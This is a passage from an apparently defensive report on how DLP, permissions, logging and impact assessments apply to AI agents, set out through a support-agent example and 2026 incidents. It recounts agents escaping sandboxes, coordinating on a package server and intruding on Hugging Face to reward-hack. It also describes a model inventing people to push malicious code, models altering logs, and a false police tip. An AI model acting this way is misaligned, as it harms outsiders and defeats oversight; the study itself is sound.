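All these methods need somebody to specify the protected data in advance. That isn't possible for false statements or faked results, which can match true statements or real results word for word. A list of gushing phrases would catch some flattery, but it would also flag praise for good work and miss an agent that calmly agrees with a bad plan.

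DLP can make a false answer easier to send than an honest one. Suppose the customer who asks about a double charge did pay twice. An honest agent might paste both transactions into its reply, including her card number. DLP would block that reply but let through a false denial, which contains no card number. If this happened often, DLP alerts, like low satisfaction ratings, would lead reviewers mostly to honest work.

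### How much data agents take

DLP inspects data on its way out, but an agent can collect more than it needs without sending any of it. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its 55 fictional tasks each required one missing piece of personal information. In one task, an agent booking a ride from an airport needed to know the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, look at a public flight-tracking page or open the user's private travel account. All three gave the same answer, but the account also exposed passport details and full itineraries.

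The researchers tested five open-weight models, with 3,300 completed runs per model in each condition. They counted a run as confidential if the agent opened the private source at any point.

| Condition | Average share of runs that opened the private source |
|---|---|
| User available, no privacy guidance | 30% |
| Same, with an urgent request | 30% |
| User unavailable, no privacy guidance | 45% |
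| User available, instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 29% |
| User available, each source labelled by intrusiveness | 23% |
| User available, instruction and labels | 15% |

An agent that picked one of the three sources at random would open the private one in 33% of runs, or 50% when the user was unavailable and only two sources remained. Without guidance, the models' averages were not much lower, which suggests that most of them gave confidentiality little weight. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b opened the private source in only 10% of runs, mainly because it often asked the user instead. When the user was unavailable, its rate rose to 42%, close to the other models' rates.

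Calling the 30% an alignment failure would be harsh, since nobody had told the models to avoid private sources. The 29% is more worrying, because those models had been explicitly told to use the least intrusive source that was sufficient. Labels helped more than the instruction did, and using both worked best. An organisation that has already labelled its data for DLP could therefore get more from the labels by showing them to its agents. The tasks were synthetic, though, and larger commercial models may do better.

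Access control could bring the rate to zero for any model by closing off the travel account. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes a similar system, AirGapAgent, which filters the user's data so that the agent receives only what the task requires. But the filter has to determine what the task requires, which is another form of the difficulty of setting least privilege.

### Is excess permission the main problem?

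Many security specialists would conclude that agents are dangerous mainly because they have too many permissions. ASD and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". NIST says that many of the identity and access problems with agents are the same ones organisations have struggled with for decades. When ASD (2026) linked an incident in August to specification gaming, it again advised restricting access and having a person review the agent's actions.

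A permission limit, like a DLP rule, works whatever the cause of the action. ASD and its partners imagine an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent without permission to change the update settings could not do this. Limits also cap losses. A support agent that handles 200 tickets a day and may refund up to $50 on each can give away at most $10,000 a day. An additional daily limit of $1,000 would cut that maximum by 90%.

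The agent can still spend the whole $1,000 on the wrong customers. After 25 refunds of $40 for headphones that only needed pairing, it reaches the limit, and the system refuses the next customer, whose headphones are broken. The limit reduces the damage from specification gaming but doesn't reveal it, because the only refund denied that day is a proper one.

Tighter permissions can similarly limit the damage from goal misgeneralization. The agent that learned to close tickets when customers stop replying will close the wrong ones during a mail fault. If it cannot delete tickets, staff can reopen them once they discover the mistake.

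Permissions do much less to prevent deception and sycophancy, because an agent needs only permission to answer in order to deceive or flatter a user. A chatbot with no tools can still tell the shop owner that her loss-making price list is excellent. But permissions can protect the evidence. If the coding agent that could not repair the billing program had been unable to edit the tests, it could still have reported success, but the failing tests would have shown that the report was false.

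An organisation also cannot assume that an agent will stay within its permissions. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or use forgotten credentials to gain more access, and OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during an evaluation in 2026. Excess permissions probably account for much of the worst damage agents could do in a single step, and removing them is the best use of the controls that organisations already have. But excess permissions are a poor explanation for failures in which an agent does permitted things for the wrong reason.

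When a limit does block a misdirected action, the log records the refused request. A support agent that repeatedly requests refunds above its limit will produce a series of denials, though a faulty batch of headphones could also lead it to make those requests.

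## Logging and alerting, tested by the incidents of 2026

A series of refused refunds in the log helps the shop only if someone notices it, works out the cause and acts in time. Security teams have a routine for getting from the event to the response. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute took harmful actions against outsiders, and the published accounts show how far the routine got each time.

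### From event to response

The refund system logs each refused refund as an event. Another program collects the logs from all the shop's systems and applies detection rules to them. One rule might match ten refused refunds from the same account within an hour. On the tenth, the program alerts the security team, and an analyst reads the surrounding records. She has to judge whether the cause is a faulty batch of headphones, a software error, a stolen token or an agent trying to raise its scores. Depending on what she decides, she might raise the limit for a day, or revoke the agent's token and have staff check its recent tickets.

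The routine can break at any step. A system records only the kinds of events someone configured it to record, and a rule covers only the patterns someone thought of. An alert may arrive in a mailbox that nobody reads at night. The analyst may explain away a real problem, or recognize it but respond too late. If recording, matching, alerting, judging and responding each worked 90% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, the routine would work only 59% of the time.

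Investigators can also search old records for things that no rule covered, but only if the agent cannot change the records. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. None of the observed attempts to falsify the record of a model's actions changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read.

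### A false-alarm calculation

Suppose the support agent handles 10,000 tickets a month and games one in every thousand. A detection rule flags 90% of the gamed tickets and 2% of the properly handled ones.

| | Gamed | Properly handled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| All tickets | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alerts are real, or about 4%. The likelihood ratio is high, at 45 (90% divided by 2%), but the odds that a ticket was gamed start at 1 to 999, so an alert raises them only to about 1 to 22. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert will work for more than 17 hours to find nine bad refunds, which cost the shop $360 if each was for $40. With about 22 false alerts for every real one, she probably won't read the last alerts as carefully as the first.

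If the rule flagged all ten gamed tickets, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms, so nearly half the alerts would be real. When a failure is rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more to the analyst than the detection rate. If the agent gamed one ticket in ten instead of one in a thousand, 83% of the original rule's alerts would be real.

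A rule based on refunds per hundred tickets would send at most a few alerts a month, but it would detect only gaming that had become common, because ten gamed tickets in 10,000 would barely change the rate.

### Why baselines work poorly for agents

Many detection rules compare a user's current activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for that user. Suppose a human support worker opens an average of 40 customer accounts a day, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4. A typical rule sends an alert at three standard deviations above the average, which for her is 52 accounts, so it would alert the security team if she opened 60 in a day.

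The support agent also opens an average of 40 accounts a day, but with a standard deviation of 15. The same rule therefore sends an alert only at 85 accounts, so a day with 60 passes unnoticed. The team could set the agent's threshold at 52 as well, but if its daily counts follow a bell curve, the alert would go off on about one ordinary day in five.

Agents vary this much partly because language models usually choose each word with some randomness. Given the same ticket twice, an agent may ask the customer a question the first time and search her order history the second time, and its later steps depend on that choice. Baselines also go out of date quickly. When the shop changes the agent's instructions or the supplier updates the model, last month's records come from a different system. If several agents share an account, the baseline combines their activity, and the average may hide one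 agent's odd behaviour.

Rules that flag what a proper run never does are more reliable. If the support agent only needs to contact addresses belonging to the shop, its couriers and its payment company, a single connection to anywhere else should trigger an alert, however much the agent's behaviour varies otherwise. Such rules are hard to write when the job itself involves strange behaviour, as in a test of hacking ability, where a proper run looks much like an attack.

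### OpenAI's three alerts

The OpenAI incident happened during such a test, called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find flaws in software and develop working attacks on them. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox that was supposed to be isolated from the internet and from the company's other systems. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents also lacked the system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, also took part.

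OpenAI gave agents shared credentials for an internal package server so that they could get the software packages they needed. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed used the server to leave a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents did not have to break into anything to do this, because the credentials were valid.

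The agents were supposed to fetch packages, but OpenAI's timeline shows them writing a file to the server as early as 20 April. Access control allowed this unusual write, but the log recorded it. If the agents had no legitimate need to write files there, an alert on any file they wrote would have gone off three weeks before the first note, and least privilege would have prevented the notes altogether. The alert would have been harder to follow up because many agents shared the same credential, so the account name would not have shown which one wrote the file.

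Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. The first of three security alerts came a month later.

| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program tries many machines to find out which services respond | An ExploitGym evaluation was using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
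| 5 July | An outage of the package server after heavy agent traffic | Somebody had created an unauthorised user and gained administrator-level control of the server | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests to identity systems | The requests came from an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents had gained wide access to internal systems | Stopped the evaluation, then blocked it from running at all |

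On 27 June, every step of the routine worked except the human judgement at the end. The system recorded the port sweep, a rule matched it, and responders traced it to the right evaluation. This probably reassured them, because agents in a hacking test may well sweep ports, so a sweep alone was weak evidence that something was wrong. The responders also found the message board, which was much stronger evidence because no proper run of the test required one. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, but responders did not discover this until 5 July.

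The July alert led to a much stronger response, but responders dealt mainly with the server, repairing it and removing the shared credential from new work. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand what the communication between agents meant. Others in the company knew, but the information had not reached the people deciding whether to resume. Agents reached the public internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

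Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

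OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating an alert about other activity. Requests aimed at OpenAI's own systems set off the alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, and those requests had contributed nothing to it. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The response was also slow at first. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03, and in that time agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store.

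Much of this activity began with tasks that the agents could not solve. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This means an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. OpenAI calls the agents' search for ready-made answers reward hacking, because the test was meant to measure whether they could find and exploit the flaws themselves.

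Security tools do not normally account for whether a task is possible. Someone who knew which tasks no model had solved could have watched those runs more closely with little effort, because there were only 198. But a list of those tasks could not have shown which agents were cheating, and some of the tasks may have been difficult but possible.

OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was to continue. Pausing by default makes sense for an agent that may be attacking other companies, because an unnecessary pause does far less harm than a missed intrusion. It would be a bad rule for the shop's refund alerts, because it would hold up 200 properly handled tickets to stop nine gamed ones.

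### A traffic alert at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

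The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

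AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The agents therefore did not escape, though investigators sometimes use that word for all these incidents. Because internet access was allowed, visits to a public code-sharing site were normal traffic. Creating a fake account there and writing a persuasive message would probably have looked much like the research AISI expected. The alert depended on the use of Tor, which stood out because it was an unusual way for data to leave. An agent that told the same lies over an ordinary connection might not have set it off.

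AISI says that its general monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI still responded much faster than OpenAI, perhaps partly because a malicious proposal on a real project was hard to explain as innocent.

The agent's behaviour also varied between runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A random sample of five runs would have had about a 30% chance of including none of these nine. A few clean runs are therefore a poor baseline, and AISI was right to examine the rest after finding one bad run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned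 about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar undetected behaviour.

As at OpenAI, the agents sometimes faced tasks that seemed impossible. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This does not fully explain the agents' unsanctioned actions, because AISI also found them in runs where the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution.

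By October, UK AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations while they run and reassessed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

### Four incidents that Anthropic found by searching

Anthropic discovered its incidents by reviewing old records. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a group of transcripts from other runs that had also had internet access. Staff came across that group in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

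All four happened in tests by the same outside partner. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that come with its released models, as is usual in such tests. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In a third, an internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it identified them as real. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

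Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations affected by the three incidents disclosed in July had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. One was a security company, though it had little time to notice because the malicious package was online for only about an hour.

An alert for any internet traffic from an evaluation that should have no internet access could probably have caught all four while they were happening. Such traffic is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, and the alert would work without determining what the agent wanted or whether it was attacking anyone. But someone has to expect that the isolation could fail, and has to put the alert on a system that the same configuration mistake cannot disable.

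After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. This is close to the 2% false-alarm rate in the shop example, but the failure was far rarer here. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts came from an incident. One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 380 working years to read them all.

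Anthropic had Claude read them instead. This second scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is good evidence that the scan can recognise incidents of this kind, but weaker evidence that no others exist, because Anthropic designed the search with these four in mind. The Claude model doing the scan may also share some blind spots with the Claude models whose behaviour it was judging.

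Anthropic has since moved detection earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Because this first response is automatic, the agent no longer keeps running when on-call staff misjudge the situation or respond slowly. A false alarm ends one test run, which matters little in research but could matter much more to a company whose agents serve customers.

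### The false police tip

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or payment, or got round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

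The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It wrote as a witness who had seen somebody nearby matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

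Inherited controls would have been unlikely to stop the tip. The form was open to the public, so the model needed no special permission to use it. The message contained no customer records or trade secrets for DLP to detect. A log entry would show that the model had submitted a form, which it may also have done acceptably on other pages. To catch the problem, a control would have had to detect that the model had seen nothing, and treat lying to the police about a murder as more serious than, say, searching a library catalogue.

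A spam filter did catch the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police department later found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it for investigation. The filter kept a false lead away from detectives, presumably without establishing that it was false. It also kept them from reading the tip and asking where it had come from, and their questions might have been the quickest way for Anthropic to find out about it.

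Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The logs had preserved the evidence all along, but logged evidence is useful only once a rule or a reader picks it out. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

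### Failed isolation or misaligned behaviour?

Many security engineers would call most of these incidents failures of isolation. A configuration mistake connected Anthropic's agents to the internet, AISI connected its agents on purpose, and OpenAI's package server gave its agents a way out. All three organizations had also switched off safeguards that customers normally have. Anthropic first described the incidents it disclosed in July as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, and it still believes the four intrusions would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Its tests suggest that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked the three intrusions it studied in depth. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure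 in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

This explanation has a practical advantage, because engineers know how to close a network connection. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that alignment failures also contributed to the incident, though it accepts that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

AISI's figures support that conclusion. It gave agents internet access across the evaluation but found no unsanctioned actions in 112 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. The numbers are small, and some of the other models may have been less capable of such actions. Still, internet access alone cannot explain why some agents used it to deceive people and most did not.

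Anthropic at first relied on the models' statements in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were simulated. After a closer look, it now thinks that the models tended to misread or disregard evidence that those systems were real, and it classifies this biased reasoning, along with recklessness, as misalignment. Opus 4.7 did recognise that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence from simulations, in which Mythos 5 often continued its attack even where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed.

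At OpenAI the two explanations are hard to separate, because the agents broke the isolation. Responders treated the compromise of 5 July mainly as a security problem and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The agents still had unsolvable tasks and were still ready to look for answers elsewhere, and they found another way out within about a day of restarting. A perfect sandbox would have contained them, but some of the weaknesses the agents used were ones nobody had known about.

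Better isolation would have prevented the worst harm in all these intrusions, and it is the first fix to make. It helps less with the police tip, because Anthropic had sent the model to live websites that it needed to reach for its task. Most deployed agents also need live connections to do their work. The shop cannot cut its support agent off from its customers or its refund system, so it has to rely on the agent to use those connections properly, or on somebody noticing when it does not.

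## Data protection impact assessments

Access rules, DLP and alerts apply to an agent that is already working. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) comes earlier, when the shop can still change the support agent's permissions, its instructions and the scores it works towards.

### When the law requires an assessment

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a controller to complete an assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, "in particular using new technologies". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

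Article 35 names three cases that always need an assessment:

- systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan
- large-scale use of criminal records or specially protected data, such as health records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

Suppose the shop sells to customers in the EU. Its support agent probably fits none of these cases, since a decision about a $40 refund is unlikely to be significant in the legal sense. But the list is not complete. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists nine more warning signs in its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), including large-scale use of data, vulnerable people and innovative technology. Under the EU guidelines that the template cites, two signs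 are usually enough to require an assessment. The shop handles 10,000 tickets a month and uses a new kind of software, so it should do one.

### What the controller has to write

Article 35 requires a DPIA to describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. The controller must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate.

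The EDPB's accompanying *Explainer* (2026) divides the risks into two groups. Some exist even if everything works as designed, such as the risk from keeping data too long. Others arise when something departs from the design, through a software bug, a wrong setting, a dishonest employee or an attack. For the second group, the controller must cover at least illegitimate access to data, its undesired modification and its disappearance. These are failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the minimum list comes from information security.

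Specification gaming could fit either group in this division. When the support agent refunds $40 to avoid explaining how to pair headphones, it does what its scores reward, so one team could say the system works as designed. Another team could call it a malfunction because the shop didn't intend the agent to do this. Neither group includes an example of specification gaming, so a team may overlook it.

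The controller then rates each risk, usually by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, and adds measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is high and the controller wants to go ahead, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority first. The authority normally has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can also stop the project. But this consultation depends on the controller's own rating, so a team that underestimates a risk will not ask for advice.

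After launch, the controller must review, where necessary and at least when the risk changes, whether it is still following the assessment.

### Changes under way in 2026

These duties were still in force in mid-2026. The UK text, current to 16 July, still requires the same four contents. The European Commission has proposed a common template and common lists of cases that need an assessment, which would replace the national lists. Lexgo, a legal news site, reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed the harmonisation but want the EDPB to be in charge of it. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise text on the GDPR changes in February. The changes were still proposals in July, when the digital rights group EDRi published its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026).

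The EDPB's own template does not depend on that law. The board consulted on it until 9 June. It plans for national authorities to adopt the final version or make their own templates compatible with it. The law firm Matheson describes using the EDPB template as voluntary for now, though it may become mandatory.

### What regulators ask of agents

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) gives the most detailed advice in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Whether using an agent requires a DPIA depends on what the agent does and with which data. But an organisation that already has an assessment for a task should review it when an agent takes over. For example, a shop that assessed its human-staffed help desk in 2022 should review that assessment if an agent starts answering customers.

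The AEPD also lists misalignment as a threat, defining it as an agent pursuing goals that diverge from those of its user, the organisation or the law. It places the threat under authorised processing, and so accepts that an agent can do harm without an intruder. This improves on a checklist of unauthorised access and lost data, but the guidance gives misalignment only two short paragraphs and no method for estimating how likely it is.

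The AEPD warns that verification before launch becomes "fragile" when the same input can lead to very different sequences of actions over time. It blames this problem on poorly controlled systems, not on agents as such. It recommends continuous, evidence-based assessment that is at least as automated as the work it supervises. One method is golden testing, in which staff rerun a fixed set of cases and compare the results with reference answers. The AEPD also wants organisations to decide when updates go live and to be able to reverse them.

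The AEPD describes a "rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard. Without human supervision or other guarantees, an agent should not combine all three of these abilities: reading material from uncontrolled sources, reaching sensitive information and acting automatically. The support agent combines them, since it reads messages from anybody, opens customer accounts and issues refunds. The shop could comply by having a person approve the refunds. That would help against hidden instructions in a message, the kind of danger the rule addresses, but much less against gamed refunds.

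The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published early views on AI agents in January 2026, though Inside Privacy notes that the ICO did not intend them as guidance. The ICO worries that organisations will define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks, and that agents will use more personal information than they need. Its examples of poor practice include connecting an agent to databases irrelevant to its task and having no way to monitor or stop it. Organisations can fix all of these problems through design, and a DPIA is a good place to find them.

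### An assessment of the support agent

A short assessment for the shop, using the main fields of the EDPB template, might look like this.

| Field | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions and settle small refunds |
| Personal data | Names, addresses, orders, payments and messages, some of which mention illness or money problems |
| How it works | The agent reads the message and the account, replies, refunds up to $50 and closes the ticket; the shop scores it on closed tickets and customer ratings |
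| Necessity | Staff could answer everything, or the agent could draft replies for staff to send; both are slower |
| Risks if it works as designed | The scores reward closing tickets, so customers who find it hard to complain twice may go without help |
| Risks if something goes wrong | The agent opens accounts it does not need, or puts false information in a customer's record |
| Measures | Access only to the account on the open ticket; an easy route to a human; staff correct wrong records; a ticket that the customer reopens counts against the score |
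| Remaining risk | Medium |
| Decision | Approve, on condition that the measures are in place at launch |

Before any customer has used the agent, the shop's team has noticed that the scores could encourage bad service and has changed them. The template has no field for a success measure, so this depended on a team member thinking to mention it. The assessment covers vulnerable people and excess access more reliably, because the template includes questions about both.

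The entry about false information is also valuable. When the agent refunds working headphones, it might record that the customer reported a fault. After three such refunds, the shop may treat her as someone who abuses its returns policy, although she only asked for instructions. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so her false record is a data protection problem as well as a sign of gaming. The same is true if the agent falsely tells a customer that she paid only once. Wrongly telling her that a keyboard is waterproof is probably not a data protection problem, because that claim is not personal data.

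The ratings are much weaker than the descriptions. Suppose the shop scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and accepts any risk where the two scores multiply to 6 or less. If it gives a false denial of a double charge a severity of 3, it can launch the agent with a likelihood score of 2 but not 3, because the risk rises from 6 to 9. The decision depends on how often this agent would falsely deny a double charge, and nobody has measured that.

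Some differences between agents are, in the terms used earlier, structurally invisible to a DPIA based only on the plan. Of the two agents that learned different rules, one closes tickets when the problem is solved and the other when the customer stops replying. They have the same purpose, data, permissions and planned safeguards, so the shop would fill in every field of the form identically for both. The same applies to an agent that reports truthfully and one that does not.

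### Scope, timing and evidence

A DPIA is required only when personal data is processed. The AEPD's guidance leaves out agents that process none, such as a system that looks for anomalies in stock market data. An agent that rewrites a billing program's tests may never touch a customer's record either. Even when personal data is involved, Article 35 is about risks to people's rights and freedoms. The pairing refund costs the shop $40 and leaves the customer $40 better off, so a privacy team could reasonably leave it out of the assessment unless it also puts a false entry in her record.

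An agent can also act outside the scope its owners planned. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.7 took user data from a real company. An assessment done beforehand could have correctly concluded that the test, as planned, involved no real people.

The controller writes the assessment before the agent starts work. The supplier has usually trained the model by then, so the shop could test it, but no one can yet observe how the agent behaves with the shop's own customers, tools and scores, or after the supplier's next update. The duty to review the assessment covers later changes, but someone has to notice that the risk has changed. If gamed refunds produce ordinary log entries and five-star ratings, the shop may see no reason to reopen the assessment.

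**Evidence.** Article 35 requires a controller to describe the planned use, assess the risks and list the measures it envisages, but it does not mention tests, so a controller can comply largely with descriptions. Under the EDPB's stricter explainer, a measure counts as "implemented" only if there is evidence that it works as intended in the live environment, and the controller should analyse whether the processing "demonstrably works as intended". These are the right things to check for an alignment failure, but the EDPB does not specify a test, a sample size or a pass mark, so a busy reviewer might accept a supplier's brochure and a successful demonstration.

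### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU AI Act adds a second assessment, which covers a wider range of issues but applies to far fewer organisations. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, public bodies and private organisations providing public services must assess most systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as in education or employment. So must any organisation that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary online shop with an AI support agent would not have to do this assessment.

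The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and how people will oversee the system. It must also say what it will do if any of these risks occur, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the authority that supervises the AI market, whereas a DPIA normally stays inside the organisation.

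This assessment is less limited in scope than a DPIA, because it covers all fundamental rights and does not depend on personal data. The complaints procedure could also help after launch. For example, a council's agent might wrongly reject benefit claims because that is the quickest way to clear its queue, and complaints could alert the council to the problem. But the organisation carries out the assessment before first use and must update it when it considers that something has changed, and the contents are again mostly descriptions. Where a DPIA already covers a point, the new assessment complements it, so weak evidence in the DPIA could carry over into the new assessment.

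The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for these high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The council could therefore run its agent for more than three years from now before having to meet this duty.

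### Could a better assessment be enough?

A good privacy officer would say this describes a bad DPIA. Article 35 protects "rights and freedoms" in general, not only privacy, and it requires reviews. The EDPB asks for evidence, and the AEPD asks for continuous testing and lists misalignment by name. On this view, the shop should do its assessment properly rather than add another control.

The law certainly allows such an assessment, and a shop that did one would be much safer. But the added safety would come from the tests. For the support agent, the assessment would have to require at least these results:

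- the share of closed tickets, including five-star ones, where a reviewer who has read the whole conversation agrees that the agent solved the customer's problem
- the share of false statements on test accounts where staff know the facts and the truth would keep the ticket open, such as a real double charge
- how often the agent's advice changes when only the customer's stated opinion changes
- what the agent does in conditions missing from its training, such as a mail fault that loses customers' replies
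- how often it opens personal data that the ticket did not require

The shop would have to repeat these tests after each change to the model, instructions or tools. Golden testing suits this because it shows when the agent's answer to an old ticket has changed. It is less useful for finding out which goal the agent has learned, since different goals may lead to the same action on every old ticket.

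The samples would also have to be large enough. If the agent games one ticket in a thousand, a review of 300 tickets has only about a 26% chance of including a gamed one. The shop would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A line in the assessment reading "staff will check a sample of tickets" could describe either review.

Few privacy teams could run all these tests themselves, but they can insist on them. The EDPB template allows conditional approval, which means the work may start only after the controller has met the stated conditions. The shop's assessment could specify each test, the number of cases and the worst acceptable result, and bar the agent from dealing with customers until someone has reported the results.

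## Specification gaming within granted permissions, and independent checks of results

The first result the shop's assessment should require is the share of closed tickets in which the support agent solved the customer's problem. The shop cannot get this from its own score, which counts a ticket as closed whether or not the agent helped the customer.

### How training turns a gap into a habit

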